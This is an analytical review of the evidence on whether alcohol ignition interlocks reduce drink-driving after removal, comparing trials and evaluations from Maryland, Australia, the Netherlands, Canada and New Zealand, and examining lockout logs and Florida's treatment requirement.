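The one-year trial found no carryover, but this shows only that interlock drivers ended up no better than drivers who had spent a year under supervision. Both groups could have improved. In the two-year trial, drivers with an interlock that hardly anyone checked did better than drivers with a human supervisor, both during the programme and after it.

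All the drivers had also completed a suspension and satisfied the medical board before entering either trial. Rauch and colleagues suggest that treatment beforehand may have made lasting change more likely, but they didn't test this. A two-year interlock might do less for people who have had no treatment.

### How far the two trials disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the control groups. The table shows the share of drivers who reoffended per year, with the two-year figures divided by two.

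| | Interlock group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| One-year trial, restriction on | 2.4% | 6.7% |
| One-year trial, afterwards | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| Two-year trial, restriction on | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| Two-year trial, afterwards | 4.1% | 5.6% |

After the interlocks were removed, the interlock groups reoffended at similar rates, 3.5% a year in the one-year trial and 4.1% in the later trial. The control groups' rates differed much more, at 2.6% and 5.6%. The one-year trial found no carryover because its control group reoffended unusually rarely in the second year. If that group had reoffended at 5.6%, like the control group in the later trial, the interlock group's 3.5% would have counted as a carryover reduction of more than a third.

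It is unclear why the control group improved so much. Beck and colleagues suggest that chronic offenders who reoffend tend to do so in the first year after getting their licences back, which would make that year the most useful time to restrain them. Leaving the 46 first-year offenders out of the second-year count would also have lowered the rate. Slow record-keeping might have contributed too. Violations in Maryland could take well over a year to reach a driver's record, and Beck and colleagues do not mention waiting for them. But missing records should have lowered the count in both groups. And in the two-year trial, the control group's rate rose slightly over time.

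The results are also statistically compatible. The after-removal rate in the two-year trial was 0.74 times the control group's, which is just inside the one-year trial's margin of error, 0.72 to 2.46. Averaging the two results, weighted by precision, gives a carryover of about 18%, with a margin of error from a 36% carryover to a 5% rebound. This average assumes that one year and two years of restriction have the same lasting effect, which Rauch and colleagues would dispute. But for someone who doubts their explanation, 18% is probably a better guess than either 26% or zero.

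### What the early reviews concluded

Experts had largely made up their minds before the results of the two-year trial came out. *Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers*, an article on how American courts deal with drink-driving, stated that interlocks cut reoffending by 50% to 90% while fitted. After the device was removed, the risk returned to the level of offenders who had never taken part.

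Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, published the first systematic review in 2004. According to Cochrane's *Alcohol ignition interlocks may stop repeat drink driving offences*, the reviewers found one randomised trial, by Beck and colleagues, and ten controlled trials without random assignment. Three more trials were under way. Rauch and colleagues give the total as 14, apparently by adding the unfinished trials to the 11 completed ones.

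The Cochrane reviewers concluded in their abstract that none of these trials provided evidence of an effect after removal. In the plain-language summary, they made the stronger claim that "there is no long-term benefit after it has been removed". The evidence supports the abstract's wording but not the summary's, because the only randomised trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile carryover, and the reviewers said that most of the other studies were not of high quality. They asked for more randomised trials.

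The Community Guide review, published in 2011, included Cochrane's 11 studies and added four more from a hand search of one journal and two sets of specialist publications up to December 2007. It did not repeat the database search. The Community Guide's *Motor Vehicle Injury Alcohol-Impaired Driving*, which summarises the review, gives a median reduction in re-arrests of 67% while interlocks were fitted, based on 13 studies. In the 11 studies with usable data on the period after removal, re-arrest rates were similar to those of offenders who had never had an interlock.

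In the review, the median rate after removal among the older studies was 0.93 times the comparison group's, a carryover of 7%. Two newer studies from New Mexico found carryovers of 9% and 18%, neither statistically significant. The review concluded that it was "unrealistic to expect" the device to have a lasting effect without additional measures, such as treatment. It also suggested longer restrictions and making drivers earn removal. Because a driver might park the car for the final few months to get a clean log, it proposed checking the odometer or requiring a minimum number of breath tests.

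The studies' results varied widely, even though the median was close to one, which indicates almost no effect. These examples from the review show the variation.

| Programme | Rate after removal relative to comparison group | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, repeat offenders | 0.52 | 0.41–0.65 |
| West Virginia, first offenders | 0.70 | 0.32–1.53 |
| Alberta, second offenders | 0.96 | 0.69–1.32 |
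| Maryland one-year trial | 1.33 | 0.72–2.46 |
| Quebec, first offenders | 1.37 | 1.21–1.56 |
| Quebec, repeat offenders | 1.93 | 1.02–3.66 |
| West Virginia, second offenders | 2.06 | 1.63–2.60 |

Illinois drivers reoffended about half as often as their comparison group, while second offenders in West Virginia reoffended about twice as often as theirs. Chance cannot plausibly explain a difference that large. The programmes may have had very different lasting effects, but the choice of comparison group is at least as likely an explanation. In Quebec and West Virginia, the researchers compared interlock users with people who had not joined the programme. Many of these people had suspended licences, which can create a false rebound, as with the suspended drivers in Alberta. In Illinois, the comparison group was drivers who had received restricted permits in the three years before the interlock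 programme began. If drink-driving or policing declined over those years, the interlock group would look better regardless of the device's effect.

The Illinois result also qualifies Rauch and colleagues' claim that their evaluation was the first to find significantly less reoffending after removal. Their study was the first randomised trial to do so, which is the more important distinction.

*Do alcohol control policies work?*, a survey of systematic reviews published between 2006 and 2017, rated the Community Guide review at high risk of bias because it did not sufficiently account for the weaknesses of its observational studies. The survey graded interlocks as only "possibly beneficial" and called for an updated review. Robert Voas, who co-wrote the Community Guide review, had also co-written five of its 15 studies, so the review was not fully independent.

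Those weaknesses matter more for the after-removal result than for the effect of the device while fitted. Even a good deal of bias would not eliminate a 67% reduction, and the randomised trial by Beck and colleagues found almost the same figure. But differences between volunteers and refusers could easily hide a carryover of 10% or 20%.

### What the two-year trial changed

The two-year trial appeared online in October 2010, five months before the Community Guide review was published but almost three years after the review's search had ended. The review's conclusion about removal was therefore out of date when it came out. The review had found no randomised evidence pointing to a lasting effect. The new trial provided some, but it was a single trial, and the margin of error around its estimate almost reached zero.

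The Community Preventive Services Task Force, the expert panel behind the Community Guide, had endorsed interlocks in April 2006 because they reduce re-arrests while fitted. Its recommendation did not depend on a lasting effect after removal, though such an effect would strengthen the case. The panel's summary lists as open questions the ideal length of a programme and whether requiring drivers to earn removal would produce longer-lasting effects than a fixed term.

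Blueprints, a US registry of crime-prevention programmes that have passed its evidence standards, certifies only the two-year version of the Maryland programme in its entry *Maryland Ignition Interlock License Restriction*, because the one-year version showed no sustained effect. Blueprints thus treats the length of the restriction as the reason for the different results, which neither trial tested. The entry also gives the lasting reduction as 32% instead of 26%. The 32% figure covers all four years, including the two when the restriction was in force. In one place the entry calls the control drivers a "no-treatment group", although by its own account they reported to probation monitors.

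Two years is a reasonable choice for a state that has to set a length, because a longer restriction prevents more offences while it lasts, even if it has no effect afterwards. Other governments have been more cautious about the lasting effect. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice's evidence summary for policymakers, *Alcohol Ignition Interlocks*, reports the Community Guide's view that lasting effects are unrealistic, but also cites two more recent studies that found some benefit after the interlock was removed.

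## Later programmes that report a lasting effect

Since the Maryland trials, evaluators in Australia, the Netherlands and Canada have also reported less drink-driving after the interlock comes off. None of them assigned drivers at random. They instead compared interlock users with similar drivers who had no interlock, and the size of the reported benefit depends heavily on how they chose those drivers.

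### New South Wales

When New South Wales began its mandatory programme in February 2015, it covered repeat offenders, people who refused a breath test, and first offenders with a blood alcohol level of 0.15% or more. A first offender at 0.149% got an ordinary driving ban instead of the interlock order given at 0.151%. Sara Rahman's 2022 evaluation for BOCSAR used this cut-off.

Hansen's study of drink-driving penalties used the same kind of comparison, which statisticians call a regression discontinuity design. Blood alcohol depends on food, metabolism and the pace of drinking, so nobody can control which side of 0.15% they fall on. People just above and just below that threshold should therefore be alike on average, even in unrecorded ways such as motivation. BOCSAR mostly compared first offenders between 0.12% and 0.15% with those between 0.15% and 0.18%, about 8,600 people in all. The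 two groups did not differ at the threshold in age, sex, neighbourhood or criminal record.

Some offenders above the 0.15% threshold never took the interlock, so the calculation has to allow for them. At the threshold, the share of offenders who started the programme rose by 63 percentage points, and reoffending during the interlock period fell by 6.4 points. If the people who started the programme account for the whole fall, the effect on them is 6.4 divided by 0.63, or about 10 points. BOCSAR's full model, which adjusts for background, gives 11 points, a reduction of 86%. In the two years after the interlock period, reoffending fell by 1.8 points among everyone above the threshold and by 3.1 points among those who started the programme.

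Two checks support the later result. Reoffending did not drop at 0.14%, 0.16% or 0.18%, where the penalty stays the same. Among first offenders from before 2015, those above 0.15% reoffended no less than those below it in the equivalent later period, so the older, heavier penalties above that level do not explain the reduction. In a third check, BOCSAR left out the people closest to the threshold, whose readings were the most exposed to rounding or manipulation, and the reduction after removal shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Leaving these people out discards much of the sample, so even a real effect might no longer be detectable.

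The estimated reductions, 11 percentage points during the interlock period and 3 points in the two years after it, also look too large. In BOCSAR's table of averages, only 3.3% and 0.75% of first offenders just below the cutoff reoffended in those periods, and a rate cannot fall by more than its starting value. The averages may be too low because they include people whose follow-up was incomplete, but the bulletin does not discuss the discrepancy. The study is therefore better evidence that reoffending fell than of how much it fell.

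Some drivers also still had an interlock in the "after" period. BOCSAR could not know when a driver without an interlock would have had one removed, so it used the same periods for everybody: nine months of disqualification, 24 months of interlock, then 24 months "after". Anyone who started the interlock late or had their term extended might still have had the device in the "after" period. This probably explains only a little of the reduction. Half of those who started an interlock did so within 23 days of the end of their ban, most bans were shorter than nine months, and the authorities extended only 6% or 7% of the orders.

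The people who refused the interlock may matter more. About a quarter of the first offenders just above the line had an interlock order and never started. They faced a five-year ban, which covers the whole "after" window, whereas offenders just below the line could usually drive again within a year. If the ban kept some of those who refused off the road, the calculation attributes to interlocks a reduction that the ban caused.

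The same problem affects BOCSAR's second analysis, which compared all eligible offenders before and after the programme began and used ineligible offenders to allow for general trends. The share who reoffended within three years of their court case fell by 3.4 percentage points, and the share who reoffended within five years fell by 6.0 points, a reduction of about 43% in each case. In the largest group, whose interlock term was two years, reoffending fell by 3.0 points during the interlock period and by 2.8 points in the two years after, so the benefit barely shrank once most of the devices had been removed. Drivers may have changed their habits, but the five-year ban on those who refused an interlock could also explain the result, since the automatic ban for most of this group had previously been three years.

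A rough calculation suggests that the ban explains only part of the effect. Before the programme, about 6% of eligible offenders committed a new drink-driving offence in the fourth or fifth year after their court case. In Alberta, suspended drivers reoffended about half as often as relicensed ones. If the ban halved offending among the quarter who refused, it would account for about 0.8 of the 2.8 percentage points.

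BOCSAR found no effect on crashes with either method. It estimated that it would have needed 39,046 people to detect a fall of 0.2 points in alcohol-related crashes, more than four times as many as it had around the threshold. The result is therefore compatible with either a useful reduction in crashes or none.

### Victoria

Victoria had required interlocks for repeat offenders since 2002. In October 2006 it extended them to first offenders with a blood alcohol level of 0.15% or more and to young drivers above 0.07%. VicRoads, the state road agency, commissioned an evaluation from a Queensland research centre and published it as *The Effect of Sanctions on Victorian Drink-Drivers* (2016). Among the newly included drivers, drink-driving offences were 27% lower while the interlock was fitted and 18% lower after they had completed the interlock term and regained an ordinary licence.

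By contrast, repeat offenders' drink-driving fell by 71% while they had the interlock, then returned to its earlier level after the device was removed. As in Maryland, the larger reduction during the restriction did not last.

The 18% is weak evidence that interlocks change people. Victoria increased its penalties for drink-driving on the same day that it extended the interlock rule, so the evaluation cannot separate their effects. Other traffic offences, such as speeding, which an interlock does not directly affect, also fell by 17% after relicensing. Because the two falls were almost equal, the likely cause is something that made these drivers more law-abiding in general, such as the harsher penalties. VicRoads found no reduction in crashes in either group.

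### The Netherlands

The Dutch programme gave drivers more support than most programmes did. Drivers kept the interlock for at least two years, while staff monitored their breath tests, gave them individual feedback and taught them about alcohol and driving. The Netherlands introduced the programme in December 2011, stopped imposing it in September 2014 and closed it in 2016 for legal reasons. It affected some drivers far more harshly than others, and it came on top of a criminal penalty for the same offence.

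Dutch police were supposed to report serious drink-drivers to the licensing agency but often did not. The unreported drivers received the criminal penalty without an interlock, and the justice ministry's research centre used them as a control group. After adjusting for differences in background, WODC (2019) found that 4% of interlock participants were reconvicted of drink-driving in the two years after the programme, compared with 8% of the control group. During the programme, almost 1% of participants were reconvicted.

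WODC used the same method to evaluate a course that offered education without an interlock. Within two years, 7% of participants were reconvicted, compared with 9% of a control group. The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, reported the results of both evaluations in *Dutch study confirms effectiveness of alcohol interlock programmes* (January 2020) and described the interlock programme as twice as effective as other sanctions.

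Both results weakened when researchers from the same centre counted everyone the agency had ordered onto a measure, including those who dropped out or never started. Blom, Boschman and Weijters (2022), in *Differentiële effectiviteit maatregelen alcohol en verkeer*, found that drivers ordered onto the interlock programme had a 29% lower risk of reoffending than the control group, while those ordered onto the education course had no lower risk. Dropouts can explain little of the change in the course's result, since 92% of those drivers completed it. The longer follow-up, until July 2021, may explain more.

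Only 57% of the drivers ordered onto the interlock programme completed it. If finishing it halved a driver's risk and dropping out made no difference, the reduction across the whole group would be 57% of 50%, or about 29%, which is what Blom and colleagues found. The match may be a coincidence, because the two studies measured risk differently. But if the programme had no effect and careful drivers were just more likely to finish it, the dropouts' higher risk would have offset the finishers' lower risk, and the overall reduction would have been close to zero.

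The remaining selection took place earlier, when the police decided whom to report. Blom and colleagues found that the police had reported lower-risk drivers more often. They adjusted for criminal record, age and other recorded characteristics, but judicial files contain little about how much people drink or how badly they want to keep their licences. The education course is a useful test because its participants came through the same reporting system and the researchers analysed them in the same way. If unrecorded differences between reported and unreported drivers could produce a 29% reduction, the education course should have shown one too.

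Another Dutch measure required the most serious offenders to take a fitness-to-drive test, which neither blocks drunk driving nor tries to teach anything. Drivers ordered to take it, however, had a 33% lower risk of reoffending than their control group. Those who failed presumably lost their licences, which may have suppressed reoffending. Selection may also have been stronger among serious offenders than among the drivers sent on the education course, which would make the interlock result less certain.

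Blom and colleagues also started counting reoffences at different points for the two groups. They started when interlock drivers finished the programme, but when control drivers' criminal cases ended, so the interlock drivers were at least two years further from their original offence. If people become less likely to reoffend as time passes after an arrest, the interlock group would look better even if the device had no lasting effect. The Maryland control groups give mixed evidence on this, because reoffending fell sharply after the first year in one trial and rose slightly over time in the other.

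Martine Blom's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Alcohol Ignition Interlock Program* (2026), reports that reoffending after the programme was more than 50% lower than among similar offenders who received only a criminal penalty. While the interlock was in place, drivers who had chosen a five-year suspension over the device reoffended about ten times as often as those who had it, but drivers who turn down an interlock may be riskier to begin with.

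The programme brought no significant benefit to people who had first been in trouble with the law before the age of 16. More than half of this group dropped out before the programme started, so the lack of benefit does not establish that such drivers are too set in their ways for an interlock to change them. Blom and colleagues suggest that some could not afford it, and say that these people continued to drive without a valid licence.

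In VU Amsterdam's announcement *Alcohol interlock proves effective* (2026), Blom says that the programme "may lead to lasting behavioural change". Elsewhere the announcement drops the "may" and describes the change as genuine. Blom's wording fits the evidence better, because the evidence consists of reconvictions and doesn't directly measure how drivers changed their behaviour.

### Nova Scotia and New Zealand

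*Nova Scotia Alcohol Ignition Interlock Program* (Vanlaar, Mainegra Hing and Robertson, 2015) reports the largest lasting effect but has one of the weakest comparison groups. The study followed 929 interlock users, all of whom also had to attend counselling. After the interlocks were removed, 1.9% of the volunteers and 3.7% of those whom the province had required to take part were convicted of an alcohol-related driving offence. In the main control group, made up of drivers who had declined an interlock, 8.9% were convicted.

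These percentages cover periods of different lengths. When Vanlaar and colleagues adjusted for time, age and sex, the decliners were still 5.4 times as likely to be convicted as the volunteers were after removal. If the programme caused this whole difference, it reduced convictions after removal by 82%. That is implausible, because the typical reduction in the Community Guide review was 67% while the device was still in the car. The decliners were much younger than the interlock users, and more of them had no vehicle. They had also passed up a chance to drive legally, which suggests differences in attitude that adjusting for age cannot remove. The study found no significant difference in crashes.

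*A Reoffending Evaluation of Alcohol Ignition Interlock Sentences in New Zealand* (New Zealand Ministry of Transport, 2022) had a better comparison group but could not measure the period after removal separately. Between 2013 and 2017, judges could choose whether to order an interlock. The evaluation matched offenders who got an order with offenders who did not, by age, ethnicity, region, criminal history and current charges. The table gives the share of each group that had reoffended by each date.

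| Time since conviction | Interlock order: drink-driving | Matched group: drink-driving | Interlock order: unrelated offences | Matched group: unrelated offences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.4% | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.1% |
| 2 years | 5.1% | 7.6% | 8.2% | 10.4% |
| 3 years | 8.9% | 11.7% | 11.8% | 14.0% |
| 4 years | 10.9% | 15.6% | 12.1% | 14.6% |

The Ministry did not know which drivers had fitted a device, or when they had removed it. One supplier reported that drivers kept the device for an average of 11 months, with a range of one to 36, so most of the offences in years three and four probably happened after removal. Subtracting the two-year figures from the four-year ones suggests that the interlock group reoffended about a quarter less in those later years. But almost all of the reduction came in the fourth year, and a habit would be unlikely to take effect so late. Fewer offenders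 had been followed for four years than for two, so the estimate is rough and the difference between the third and fourth years may be noise.

Offenders with an interlock order also committed about a fifth fewer unrelated offences in the first two years. Judges may have chosen people with steadier lives or people who could afford the device, but the data contained nothing about jobs or income to test this. If the gap in unrelated offences reflects how much less likely this group already was to offend, the 33% reduction in drink-driving at two years shrinks to about 15%. That correction may be too large, because being able to drive to work could itself reduce other offending.

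### What the programmes have in common

Evaluators have suggested that longer terms, more support or a clean record before removal might explain why some programmes have a lasting effect, but none of these explanations fits all the programmes.

| Group | Time on the device | Support | Reported reduction after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales, repeat low-range offenders | 12 months | Doctor's visits | 3.0 points |
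| New South Wales, largest group | 24 months | Doctor's visits | 2.8 points |
| Netherlands, everyone ordered to take part | At least 24 months | Individual feedback and education | 29% |
| Nova Scotia, volunteers | Less than 12 months | Counselling | 82% |

Two years is a common length, and Maryland's trials also found a lasting reduction after two years but not after one. In New South Wales, however, doubling the term did not increase the reduction after removal. The offenders with shorter terms had lower alcohol readings, which confounds the comparison, but the result does not support the idea that a second year makes the difference. Nova Scotia's volunteers spent less time on the device than either group, although selection probably accounts for much of their result.

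All the programmes in the table put drivers in contact with someone who could talk to them about drinking. BOCSAR suggests the doctor's visits may be one reason the effect lasted in New South Wales. In Transport for NSW's *Evaluation of the Mandatory Alcohol Interlock Program* (2024), 66% of surveyed participants said the interlock had made it easier to separate drinking from driving, but only about one in five spoke positively about the support services.

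The Dutch results offer some evidence on the role of support, because the Netherlands tried education both with and without an interlock. Education alone seems to have achieved little. The interlock programme did better, either because of the device itself or because two years of feedback based on each driver's own breath tests helped more than a course could. The Netherlands never tested an interlock without the feedback, so the evaluations cannot show which explanation is right. The main evidence that close support may be unnecessary comes from Maryland's two-year trial, where hardly anyone checked the drivers' results.

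A clean final period is the least tested of the three. New South Wales requires one, and New Zealand also sets exit conditions. Nova Scotia did not apply such a rule systematically, and Vanlaar and colleagues recommended that it consider doing so. None of these evaluations compared drivers who had to earn removal with similar drivers who only had to reach an end date.

The rule can also distort an evaluation. Drivers who keep failing tests stay on the device for longer, so the first to have it removed are those who were already doing well. A study that follows only drivers whose device has been removed will then find a low reoffending rate, even if the rule has changed nobody's behaviour. BOCSAR avoided this by using the same dates for every driver, which is why its "after" period includes some who still had an interlock.

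### Whether selection explains the pattern

Selection inflates some of these results. The reported carryover is largest in Nova Scotia, where the comparison group was people who had turned the interlock down. In the Netherlands, it falls from about 50% to 29% when the researchers include the dropouts. In Maryland's two-year trial, which randomly assigned people to the interlock, it was 26%. The benefit was smaller where the comparison was fairer, although the programmes also differed in other ways.

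But the benefit persists in the fairer comparisons. Selection by motivation cannot easily explain the New South Wales result, because offenders could not choose which side of 0.15% they fell on. The Dutch education course shows that the police's choice of whom to report does not automatically produce a lower reoffending rate. The main weaknesses of these two studies differ from each other and from that of the Maryland trial, which was randomised but only just statistically significant, so a single hidden bias is unlikely to explain all three results.

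A two-year programme can probably reduce drink-driving by roughly a fifth to a third after the device comes out. Reports of a reduction of half or more probably reflect who took part as well as what the programme did. Even the lower estimate is uncertain, because evaluators are more likely to publicise a lasting benefit than its absence, and because the programme for repeat offenders in Victoria worked well for years but had no lasting effect.

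### The British debate

Britain has no national interlock programme for offenders. In November 2026 the RAC, a motoring organisation, cited the lasting effect as part of its case for one in a letter to the road safety minister, Justin Madders. The government was then preparing to respond to consultations that covered interlocks. Road Safety GB's *RAC urges Government to introduce alcolocks for repeat drink-drive offenders* sets out the RAC's evidence.

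The most striking figures came from France, where between 1.6% and 2.1% of drivers reoffended after an interlock programme, compared with 6% of those who had only a licence suspension. Taken at face value, this is a carryover of 65% to 73%, about as large as the usual effect of an interlock that is still fitted. In its account, Road Safety GB does not explain how drivers ended up in each group or how long they were followed. If French drivers could choose between an interlock and a suspension, or if the authorities offered interlocks to drivers who seemed less likely to reoffend, the two groups would have differed from the start, as they did in Nova Scotia.

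The RAC also cited a 17% fall in reoffending in California among drivers who fitted an interlock within two years of arrest, and a fall of nearly a third in Florida among drivers who had taken part in a programme. The Californian figure, as reported, does not separate reoffending while the device was fitted from reoffending after it was removed, so it is not evidence of a lasting effect.

Simon Williams, the RAC's head of policy, said that interlocks can reduce later drink-driving "when implemented effectively", a more cautious claim than the French numbers might suggest. But the RAC wants them for repeat offenders, and the evidence on that group is mixed. Maryland's repeat offenders did better after two years with an interlock restriction, while Victoria's returned to their old rate of offending. A British scheme could help settle the question if the government randomly assigned eligible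 drivers to terms of different lengths and kept counting offences after the devices came out.

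## What drivers learn under the device, and what treatment and monitoring add

Months of breath tests from interlock logs, along with blood samples and interviews, suggest that most drivers learn to separate drinking from driving while the device is fitted, but go on drinking about as much as they did when it was installed. Researchers need these sources because conviction records show only whether drivers reoffend, not how their behavior changed.

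### Fewer lockouts, about the same drinking

Lockouts become rarer the longer a driver has the device. A study of 7,433 interlock users by Vanlaar, McKiernan and Robertson found that 54% had at least one lockout in the first three months, compared with 22% in the last three months of a two-year term (cited in Voas, Tippetts and colleagues, *Mandating Treatment Based on Interlock Performance*, 2016). Marques, Voas and colleagues analysed more than three million breath tests in Alberta and found that the share of driving that involved a positive test fell steadily (*Behavioral monitoring of DUI offenders with the alcohol ignition interlock recorder*, 1999).

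Some of this decline could come from attrition, because drivers who keep failing are more likely to lose their place in a programme, leaving the better performers at the end. But in Maryland's third interlock trial, violations also fell over time among drivers with unbroken logs, so attrition can't fully explain the decline.

A driver can avoid lockouts by drinking less, driving less, or separating the two. Voas expected most people to separate them, because that disturbs their lives least. The number of engine starts hardly changed over the months, which suggests that drivers didn't avoid lockouts by driving less. But engine starts don't show who was driving. In *The impact of interlock installation on driving behavior and drinking behavior* (2020), Nochajski, Manning and colleagues surveyed 166 interlock users before and during use and found that other people drove the car more often once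 it had the device. A steady number of starts could therefore hide a fall in the offender's own driving.

Biological tests measure drinking more reliably than engine starts measure driving. Alcohol leaves traces in blood, hair and urine for days or months, so a laboratory can detect drinking that a person would not admit to. In *Estimating driver risk using alcohol biomarkers, interlock blood alcohol concentration tests and psychometric assessments*, Marques, Tippetts and colleagues (2010) recruited 534 convicted drivers in Alberta who had installed interlocks, and took blood from 302 of them at the start. Voas reports that the researchers compared six markers at enrolment and removal and found no change in total drinking, although the drivers timed their drinking to avoid lockouts.

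Only 171 drivers gave blood at follow-up, so the before-and-after comparison includes far fewer people than the 300 usually quoted. The missing drivers may have been drinking more than the rest, or may just have been harder to reach. With a group this size, the study could also have missed a modest fall in average drinking. It is good evidence against a large fall in drinking under the device, but weaker evidence that drinking did not fall at all.

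### Before the arrest and after the device

The Canadian researchers took their first samples when drivers enrolled, some time after the arrest. If the arrest had frightened people into drinking less, the samples would not have shown the drop. Voas, Tippetts and colleagues, in *Changes in Alcohol Use and Drinking and Driving Outcomes From Before Arrest* (2021), covered this earlier period in their interviews with the 153 New York drivers.

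In the eight weeks before their arrests, participants had about two drinks a day and drove while over the legal alcohol limit about three times a month, according to Newswise.

| Period | Drinking | Driving after drinking |
|---|---|---|
| Between arrest and installation | Down 50% | Down 82% |
| With the interlock fitted | Little further change | Down a further 58% |
| After removal | Slightly up | Back to about the level before installation |

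Most of the improvement came before anyone had an interlock. If the percentages apply to the three monthly trips over the limit, a typical participant went from about 36 such trips a year to between six and seven after the arrest, which is almost nine-tenths of the total fall, and then to about three with the device.

The arrest probably caused less of the change than these figures suggest. Police are more likely to catch people during a spell of frequent drunk driving, so some drivers would have cut back anyway. The drivers also described the period before the arrest from memory, several months later, and many faced legal limits on driving in the months after it. With no comparison group, the researchers could not separate these explanations.

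After the device was removed, drink-driving rose again but stayed well below the level before the arrest. Voas and colleagues describe this as a return to the level before installation and give the rise as 58%. But reversing a 58% fall, such as from 100 trips to 42, takes a 138% rise. Either the researchers calculated both percentages from the same starting level, or the return was only partial. They also lacked some information for some participants and compared slightly different sets of people at each stage.

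Even if drunk driving returned fully to its level before installation, drivers might still have learned something from the interlock. Legal restrictions were probably keeping many of them off the road before installation, but they could drive freely after removal. If they then drove much more without making more drunk trips than before installation, they had kept some of their improvement. The interviews leave open whether this happened, but they show that whatever the device added while it was fitted largely disappeared after removal.

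The survey by Nochajski and colleagues, largely the same team, gives more detail on how people changed their drinking. With the device installed, they averaged 3.1 drinks per occasion, down from 4.9 before, but the number of occasions rose by a third. Together, these figures imply that total drinking fell by only about 15%. Participants also drank less often in bars, stopped less often for a drink after work, and drank in fewer places. The share who did not drink at all rose from 2% to 14%.

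These drivers had shifted to drinking smaller amounts more often, in places they did not have to drive home from. This could make them safer even if they drank the same weekly total, because someone who has three drinks at home is less likely to be over the limit the next morning than someone who has six in a bar. However, the sample was unusual in that women made up 43% of it, compared with about a tenth of the drivers in the Maryland trials, and 83% of participants had jobs. People with less stable lives may find it harder to change their drinking in this way.

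### What drivers say they learned

The 405 participants surveyed in New South Wales also described what had made it easier to separate drinking from driving. Some had learned how long alcohol stays in the body, and particularly that they could still be over the limit the morning after drinking. Others said that being unable to start the car had got them into the habit of keeping drinking and driving completely separate. Some also came to take the dangers more seriously.

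These answers fit the logs and the interviews, as well as two of the possible routes to a lasting effect, better judgement and routine. But people who have just completed a court-ordered programme may tell an evaluator what they think the authorities want to hear, and people who feel that something has become easier may not keep doing it.

Transport for NSW found that 92% of participants failed at least one breath test, with an average of about 25 failures each. The standard deviation was 39, and since nobody can fail fewer than zero tests, a minority of drivers must have failed far more often than the rest. Most participants may have failed only occasionally and learned that they could still have alcohol on their breath the morning after drinking, but that minority kept failing even after dozens of blocked starts.

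The learning also seems to have been narrow, because repeat offenders with high alcohol readings learned when not to drive after drinking but did not become more careful drivers in general. In the three years after their court cases, they committed more traffic offences of other kinds than expected, while repeat offenders with low readings committed fewer. Transport for NSW suggests that the programme let the higher-risk drivers return to the road sooner.

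Drivers can keep the skills they learned under the interlock and still stop using them once it is removed. A driver who has learned how long a bottle of wine takes to clear, and has found a reliable taxi firm, still knows both the day after removal. But if the driver still drinks as much and still wants to drive home, the easiest option may be to go back to driving after drinking. This would explain how lockouts can fall by more than half while the device is installed, even though several evaluations find little lasting benefit. It also explains why researchers have looked for something to add to the interlock.

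### Lockouts as a measure of risk

Drivers who keep failing tests are the most likely to reoffend later, so the device measures risk as well as blocking drink-driving. A police record may contain two or three arrests over many years, while the average interlock in Alberta logged more than 2,300 breath tests over about nine months, or eight or nine a day, according to Marques, Tippetts and Voas in *During alcohol interlock use, elevated BACs in morning or declining vehicle use*. The rate of positive tests in the first several months strongly predicted a new drink-driving offence after the device was removed. *Behavioral measures of drinking* (Marques, Voas and Tippetts, 2003) examined 23 million tests from about 10,000 users in Quebec and Alberta to predict later convictions.

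Voas describes the same pattern among 19,959 first offenders in Florida, who had the interlock for six months. Researchers divided them into five groups by number of lockouts and followed them for years after removal. The groups with more lockouts reoffended more.

A failed breath test between seven and nine in the morning usually results from heavy drinking the night before. One such failure might be a mistake by someone who thought the alcohol had worn off, but a driver who keeps failing at that hour is either drinking very heavily or not learning from the lockouts.

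Declining use of the car also predicted reoffending. This is less obvious, because a person who drives less has fewer chances to fail a test and may have an excellent log. But that person may be using another vehicle or waiting for the programme to end, without learning to separate drinking from driving. Maryland has a rule that partly addresses this. CrimeSolutions' *Maryland Ignition Interlock Program*, an entry in the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, reports that the state expects at least 50 engine starts in every 30-day period and requires a written explanation from anyone who falls short.

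The interlock log is more useful for ranking groups by risk than for identifying which drivers will reoffend. Florida extended the interlock term for first offenders with three or more violations. After the device was removed, about 4% of these drivers had a new recorded offence each year, against 2% of those who finished on time. Counting undetected drink-driving would raise both figures, but a court that treated every driver with three violations as a future offender would often be wrong.

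The log also seems to add less to predictions of reoffending once a court knows the driver's history. In the Florida treatment study, Voas and colleagues combined earlier offences, the alcohol reading at arrest, the length of the interlock sentence and the local arrest rate into one score, and four measures of interlock performance into another. A one-unit rise in the history score roughly doubled the risk of reoffending. A one-unit rise in the interlock score increased it by about 16%, which was not quite statistically significant. This probably understates the log's value, because the analysis left out drivers with no violations, who would have provided the sharpest contrast.

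### Treatment after three violations

Florida uses the log to decide who needs treatment. Since 2008, the state has required drivers with three violations to see a certified counsellor. A violation is two lockouts within four hours, each for a reading above 0.05%. Requiring a second lockout helps rule out readings caused by alcohol left in the mouth.

The counsellor assesses the driver and draws up a personal plan, usually 8 to 12 weeks of individual or group therapy. Counsellors can see the violation reports and may discuss them, but the therapy does not centre on them. The interlock stays in the car until the counsellor certifies that the driver has completed the plan. A driver who refuses goes back to having no licence.

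Voas and colleagues studied Florida drivers with more than one drink-driving offence who installed an interlock between October 2008 and December 2012. They identified 640 who had been ordered to attend treatment, had finished their time on the interlock and had been driving without it for at least a year. The comparison group was 806 drivers who had one or two violations and so were not required to attend treatment. The researchers matched the groups on driving history, interlock record and time on the device.

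Over a follow-up of 12 to 48 months after removal, the treated group's risk of reoffending was 32% lower, with a margin of error from 9% to 49%. The treated drivers committed 88 new offences, about 41 fewer than expected without treatment. The reduction was similar for people with two previous offences and for those with three or more. The estimate mostly reflects the first two years, since only 165 treated drivers had been followed into a third.

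Everyone in both groups had used an interlock, so the 32% estimates what treatment adds to an interlock, not how either group would have compared with drivers who never had one. If interlock users without treatment return to their old risk after removal, a 32% reduction would be a carryover of about a third. The carryover would be larger if their risk ends up lower than it was before the interlock, and smaller if it ends up higher.

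The groups also differed in ways that are hard to correct for. The treated drivers had performed worse on the interlock, which should have raised their reoffending and made treatment look less effective. But 58% of the comparison drivers had three or more earlier offences, against 45% of the treated drivers, which would make treatment look more effective. Although the researchers adjusted for this difference, driving history predicted reoffending so strongly in their model that an imperfect adjustment could matter.

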